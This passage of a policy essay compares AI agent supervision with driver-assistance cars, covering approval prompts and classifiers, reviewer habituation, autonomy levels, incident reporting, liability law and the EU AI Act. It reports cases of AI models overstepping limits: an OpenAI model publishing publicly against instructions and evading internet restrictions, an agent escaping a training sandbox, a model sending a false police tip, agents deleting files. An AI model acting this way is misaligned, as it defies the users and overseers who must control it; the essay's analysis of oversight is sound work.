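Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but the more serious problem is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no database to lose and no colleagues to answer to, and they probably knew the code less well than a developer knows their own. Any of these differences could make real users more careful than the testers. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

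These objections are unlikely to close such a wide gap for typical users. Even developers three times as vigilant as the testers would block only about 41% of the dangerous commands. The objections matter more for a careful minority, about whom we can learn very little from an average of paid testers.

A high blocking rate means little if the classifier also blocks a lot of harmless work, and the announcement gives no figure for this in the experiment. But in an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4%. The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier to catch than those the classifier sometimes faces in practice. In Anthropic's March test, it missed 17% of 52 real oversteps.

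Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use showing that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

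Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so their low rejection rate for commands evidently isn't just general deference to the agent. But users often reject a plan because they want something done differently, and they might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong design. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous step in one.

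Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, whereas a plan or a comparison of old and new code gives the user much more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python script called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The same paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Approval prompts with too little information contributed to 31 of them, and automatic approval to 80. Some of the testers' failures may also have come from not understanding what they read, although Anthropic describes the commands it used as clearly dangerous.

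Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, and Anthropic had advised people to review high-stakes changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have included riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions but three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer. The real flagging rates could just as well widen auto mode's advantage, but without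 them the comparison adds little to the experiment.

### Consumers who said no more often

People did far better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the task.

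The set-up favoured the participants. More than a third of the actions should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any money or data involved, and 18 prompts are too few to tire most people. Together, the two experiments suggest that people can review an agent's actions reasonably well when bad ones are common and easy to understand, conditions that are both rare with coding agents.

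The 60% also depends on what counts as going too far. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. If that action is excluded, they blocked about 68%. But 12 of them let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

Yan tried two ways to reduce the number of prompts. In the first, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 54% of the seven, so having fewer decisions did not make them noticeably stricter. In the second, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the seven.

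The standing rules did badly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. In 56 of these cases, the participant had earlier answered "never" to a question about the same action, but they still approved it in 24 of the 56. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

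All three groups said they felt well in control, even though they differed in how much they blocked. A company may therefore learn little about whether customers are in charge of its agent by asking them if they feel in charge.

### Reviewing finished code

Developers often have another chance to catch an agent's mistakes, because a person usually reviews a proposed change to a shared project before accepting it. The reviewer has no time limit and can see the whole change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people become less strict as they review more of these proposals. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten proposals from coding agents in public projects between January and July 2025.

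Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

The simplest innocent explanation is that the agents got better, and Yu and colleagues can't rule it out because they had no measure of code quality. They could rule out that the proposals got smaller and that reviewers became more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The rise also tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. New models reach experienced and inexperienced reviewers at the same time, so this counts somewhat against better agents as the whole explanation.

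Yu and colleagues favour habituation, in which people look less closely after a run of good results. The drop in comments fits that explanation, but it also fits better code, which needs fewer comments. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, most likely because proposals waited longer in a queue, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

The headline figure also makes the change look larger than it was for most people. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by only 6.7 points. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Even at the end, they approved fewer than half of the proposals, far below the 97% for permission prompts.

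A September 2026 follow-up makes habituation look less certain. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the wording of about 10,000 comments from the same reviews. It confirmed the rise in approvals but described it as small. Habituation should have made comments vaguer or more repetitive, but four standard measures, including technical detail and whether a comment asked for something specific, showed no such change. Reviewers commented less often, but their average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Individual reviewers' wording did drift, but in different directions, and the clearest shifts came after the change in approvals.

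Neither study can show whether reviewers missed more defects, because nobody knew how many there were. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by planting defects. Each of the 36 participants had six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

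Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond what the study required, but they ran a test that could have exposed the problem only about half the time. Many reran the supplied example or asked the same agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

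Participants also rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they had missed a defect. More skilled programmers caught more defects. Frequent users of agents did no better than people who rarely used them, which weakens the hope that people will learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence that a single success can restore misplaced trust.

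Feedback had a clearer effect. After participants saw, halfway through, how their first three solutions had actually performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, and one participant said they had suspected a trap. Developers outside a laboratory seldom get such feedback, and may not learn for months that they approved a defect.

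## Which lessons from cars apply to AI agents, and which do not?

The lessons about reporting incidents and testing fixes apply to AI agents almost unchanged. Limiting where an agent can operate is harder than it is for a car, because nobody can draw a map of an agent's task. The lessons about supervision need the most revision. The driver is the main safeguard in a Level 2 car, but with AI agents, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did.

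### Match supervision to capability

NHTSA's main complaint about Autopilot was that Tesla had combined a capable system with a weak check on the driver. Agent makers can make the same mistake, but they can also adjust capability and supervision separately, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers let it operate without the user's involvement. To show that this is a design choice, it keeps the model, tools and request (for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy) the same and changes only the user's role.

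| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summaries while the user leads the research | Controls the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work | Edits the plan or takes over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for the user's views | Comments, requests changes or pauses it |
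| 4 | Approver | Works alone until something blocks it or needs sign-off | Approves, rejects or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Uses an emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to decide how strictly an organisation should govern an agent, and cites the SAE levels as evidence that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation. The SAE levels did serve as one, but Tesla's system stayed at Level 2 while its software took over nearly every decision in a trip. An agent's level can similarly stay the same while its users make far fewer decisions. Auto-review removed almost all of the approval requests that Codex sent its users, yet those users could count as "approvers" both before and after.

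Supervision should also depend on whether an action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this is a property of the action and does not change with who approves it. Unlike a driver who has moved into an occupied lane, a developer can undo a bad edit by restoring yesterday's version of the file. An agent could therefore edit files with saved versions freely and leave the review for later, but wait for approval before making payments, sending messages or deleting live data.

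Some actions only look reversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that published its work on a public programming challenge despite instructions to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea in a series of record-setting entries. The harm was slight, but it would not have been if the agent had published a password.

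The tester experiment suggests that a more capable agent needs a stronger check, but that a person doesn't have to perform it. Automated checks have weaknesses too. Every user of a product relies on the same classifier, so they are all exposed to the same errors, whereas careless people miss different things. Many checks also evaluate only one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step of a long task could look acceptable even when the steps together led to something the user would not have approved. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it.

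Agents might also exploit a human supervisor's inattention. Feng and colleagues ask how developers could detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades a disengaged user to approve riskier actions. The evidence from cars doesn't help answer this question, because cars don't try to persuade their drivers.

### Enforce the operating domain in software

GM limited Super Cruise to mapped highways, and this limit held whether or not the driver was paying attention. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a sandbox and limits on its tools, logins and data. These limits can matter more than supervision. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator could do little damage even if it ran unsupervised all day.

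For most useful agents, the right limit is harder to choose. An agent asked to fix a bug may access a colleague's code, a supplier's website or a live database, and a sandbox that excluded all of these would prevent much of the work people want done.

Agents may also look for ways past their limits. In the programming challenge, OpenAI's model took about an hour to get around restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet. Earlier models had given up. A mapped boundary works equally well however capable the car is, but a more capable agent may escape a sandbox that contained earlier models. Developers therefore need to retest the sandbox with each new model.

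In the same case, the model's users had told it to post only on Slack, but it followed the challenge's instructions to publish results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A car has little to interpret when a driver taps the indicator stalk. But if someone asks an agent to "sort out" a subscription, two honest people could later disagree about whether the request authorised paying a cancellation fee. Fixed rules avoid some of these disputes, but users have to think of the relevant action in advance, and the participants in Yan's experiment mostly put off such decisions.

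### Show the mode and name the product accurately

Mode confusion is dangerous in a car because the driver may have only seconds to correct it. An agent's user mostly needs to know the mode before leaving the agent to work, so clearly stating at the start of a run what the agent may do without asking helps more than showing a small icon. Users have many chances to mistake the mode, because the default can differ between plans, apps and unattended runs of the same product. But there seems to be little evidence on how often they do, so this lesson relies more on the analogy with cars than the others do.

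An agent's display should also show who is approving its actions. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, because agents increasingly call on other agents. A log may therefore record that "the user" approved an action that no person ever saw.

Names are probably a smaller problem for agents than for cars. OpenAI called one of its browsing agents Operator, although Feng and colleagues use that term for the person in charge and class the product at Level 2. But one agent's name usually covers several permission settings, which its maker may change every few weeks. Buyers would learn more from a current list of the actions the agent takes without approval than from the name.

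### Require incident reports and logs

NHTSA learned about many Autopilot crashes because it had ordered carmakers to report them. AI companies have more freedom to choose what they disclose. At a US Senate hearing around 1 October 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the lack of mandatory reporting for rogue models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that the law does not require companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile group exploits them, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A California law passed in 2025 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but it focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a typical case of an agent deleting a database.

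On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. It acted after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). NHTSA's order is more useful because it specifies which crashes companies must report and when.

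A similar order for agents would need to define an incident. Carmakers can use an airbag deployment as a threshold, but agents have no such obvious signal. Regulators could start with unauthorised actions that cannot be undone or that affect someone else's system. They would also need the total number of actions by software version and approval mode, because otherwise the most widely used agent might look the most dangerous.

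Agents should be easier to investigate than cars in one respect, because they can record every action and their failures don't destroy the recorder, as a car crash can. But tracing responsibility gets harder when agents from several companies work together. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, proposes logs at every handoff and identity standards that link each agent to its developer. Without those standards, even a complete log might not show which company was responsible.

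### Test whether the fix worked

It is hard to tell whether the 2023 Autopilot recall worked, partly because nobody can rerun a fatal crash with the same driver and new software. Agent developers can do something close to that when an agent fails.

After the failures, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, trained it to remember instructions better and added the new monitor. It tested the changes by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

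This is a better test than counting how many users received an update, but OpenAI gave no catch rates and graded the results itself. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. The model also doesn't always repeat a mistake in a replay, so a replay without mistakes can be luck.

Replays cover only failures the company already knows about. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The escape happened during training, so it does not show that the earlier fix had failed.

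A release can also change many users' agents at once, as Tesla's updates do with its cars. Each Tesla, however, meets its own hazards on its own road, with a driver who might notice them, whereas thousands of agents could read the same malicious web page in an afternoon, with the same classifier approving what they do next. But central control also lets a company withdraw a bad release quickly, or try it on a random half of its users first.

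### Who answers for what an agent does?

An agent cannot be sued or prosecuted, because the law does not treat it as a person. Responsibility has to fall on its user, the business that deployed it, or the company that built it, and US law does not clearly settle which.

Law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that, under current law, US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. An injured person would then have to prove that the company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry has few settled standards of care. Companies' own figures on how many dangerous actions their classifiers miss could become evidence for either side.

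Criminal law has a clearer gap. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which prosecutors would struggle to establish if an agent broke into a system on its own. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and would make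 it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal appears to have become law.

Some legal defences are already failing. California's AB 316 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. That ruling concerned published statements rather than actions. A company might defend itself more successfully against a user who had agreed to approve each step, as Tesla did against drivers in its early trials.

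Scholars disagree about how much new law is needed. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI largely fits traditional tort law, the law of civil wrongs. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks distinctive problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. An article in Lawfare compares agents to other products and argues that the producer is usually best placed to reduce the risk. But Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) identifies essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

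The think tank interface suggests the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a parallel. Under that Act, the government's authorisation of a car makes clear when responsibility moves from the user to a company. Nobody authorises agents this way, and a user can change the approval mode mid-task. A law for agents could use a different trigger, such as the moment the company's classifier starts approving actions in the user's place.

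The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) will make the rules on compensation stricter for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, including defects introduced by updates under their control. It also covers destroyed or corrupted data that isn't used for professional purposes, so a family might have a claim if an agent destroyed its photographs. A business that lost its customer database would have to rely on other law.

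### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Companies must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, which comes close to requiring that supervision match capability.

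The Act also requires companies to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, and it did not prevent the Mountain View driver's fatal crash.

An update can trigger a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the company did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Removing the confirmation step from a hiring agent could well qualify. But a company could avoid a new assessment by including the later removal in its original plans, provided the system would still comply without the step. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company carries out the assessment itself. In that respect the Act is closer to American self-certification of cars than to European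 type approval.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even after those dates, an agent that edits code or books flights would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, so letting a classifier approve its actions instead of the user would not require a new assessment under them.

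### How much autonomy should agents have?

OpenAI favours releasing AI in steps. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in that post. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the post inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

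OpenAI's strongest evidence for its approach is the long-running model, which failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had missed. But OpenAI found these failures during limited, monitored internal use, which resembles Google's trial with its own employees more than Tesla's sales to the public. The case supports starting small and being willing to stop, but it provides much less evidence on whether customers should be the testers. Society also needs time to adapt between steps, and Anthropic took less than five months to move auto mode from preview to default.

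Feng and colleagues want developers to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately. They propose "autonomy certificates", which set the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit evidence to an outside body, which would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, though renewal might be quicker for minor changes. This is close to type approval for cars, which also requires someone to decide which changes are minor. That decision would come up more often for agents, since Anthropic changes Claude Code every few days.

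*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that risks to people rise as users cede more control, and it opposes agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. The evidence from cars doesn't fit a steady rise in risk. Waymo's driverless cars have a better-supported safety record than supervised systems, and the most dangerous stage may be the middle one, where people stop watching too early. But Waymo's cars operate within tight constraints on where they drive, so they are not fully autonomous in the paper's sense. Their success therefore conflicts with the paper's general claim about risk but is compatible with its proposed limit on agents.

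*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a concern that certifying individual agents would not address. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces that contribution, human influence could erode even without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

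Driver assistance offers limited support for Kulveit's argument. A long series of small releases moved most driving decisions to software, and even Europe's rules don't expressly require anyone to assess the releases' combined effect. But regulators reversed some steps, such as the rolling stop. Driving is also one task among many, and losing influence over it is very different from losing influence over a government.

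### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued publicly about the same question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less.

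Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI uses the term "silent consensus" for the expectation that machines will take over. He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share this expectation because they think a takeover is inevitable, not because they think it would be good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)).

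On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that some automation might need to slow or stop, including AI that builds more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

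Anthropic's CEO accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He has a point about approval prompts, since OpenAI and Anthropic both began handing approvals to software in spring 2026.

Amodei's distinction works well for cars, because a passenger in a driverless taxi still decides where to go. It is less clear for an agent that chooses which job applicants an employer interviews, because that single task also gives the agent power over other people. The argument from statistics also has limits. Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads, but few of the decisions people might hand to an agent have outcomes that are as easy to count.

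On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present such limits as a way to preserve human control. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Constantin noted that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. European type-approval rules specify all three for cars.
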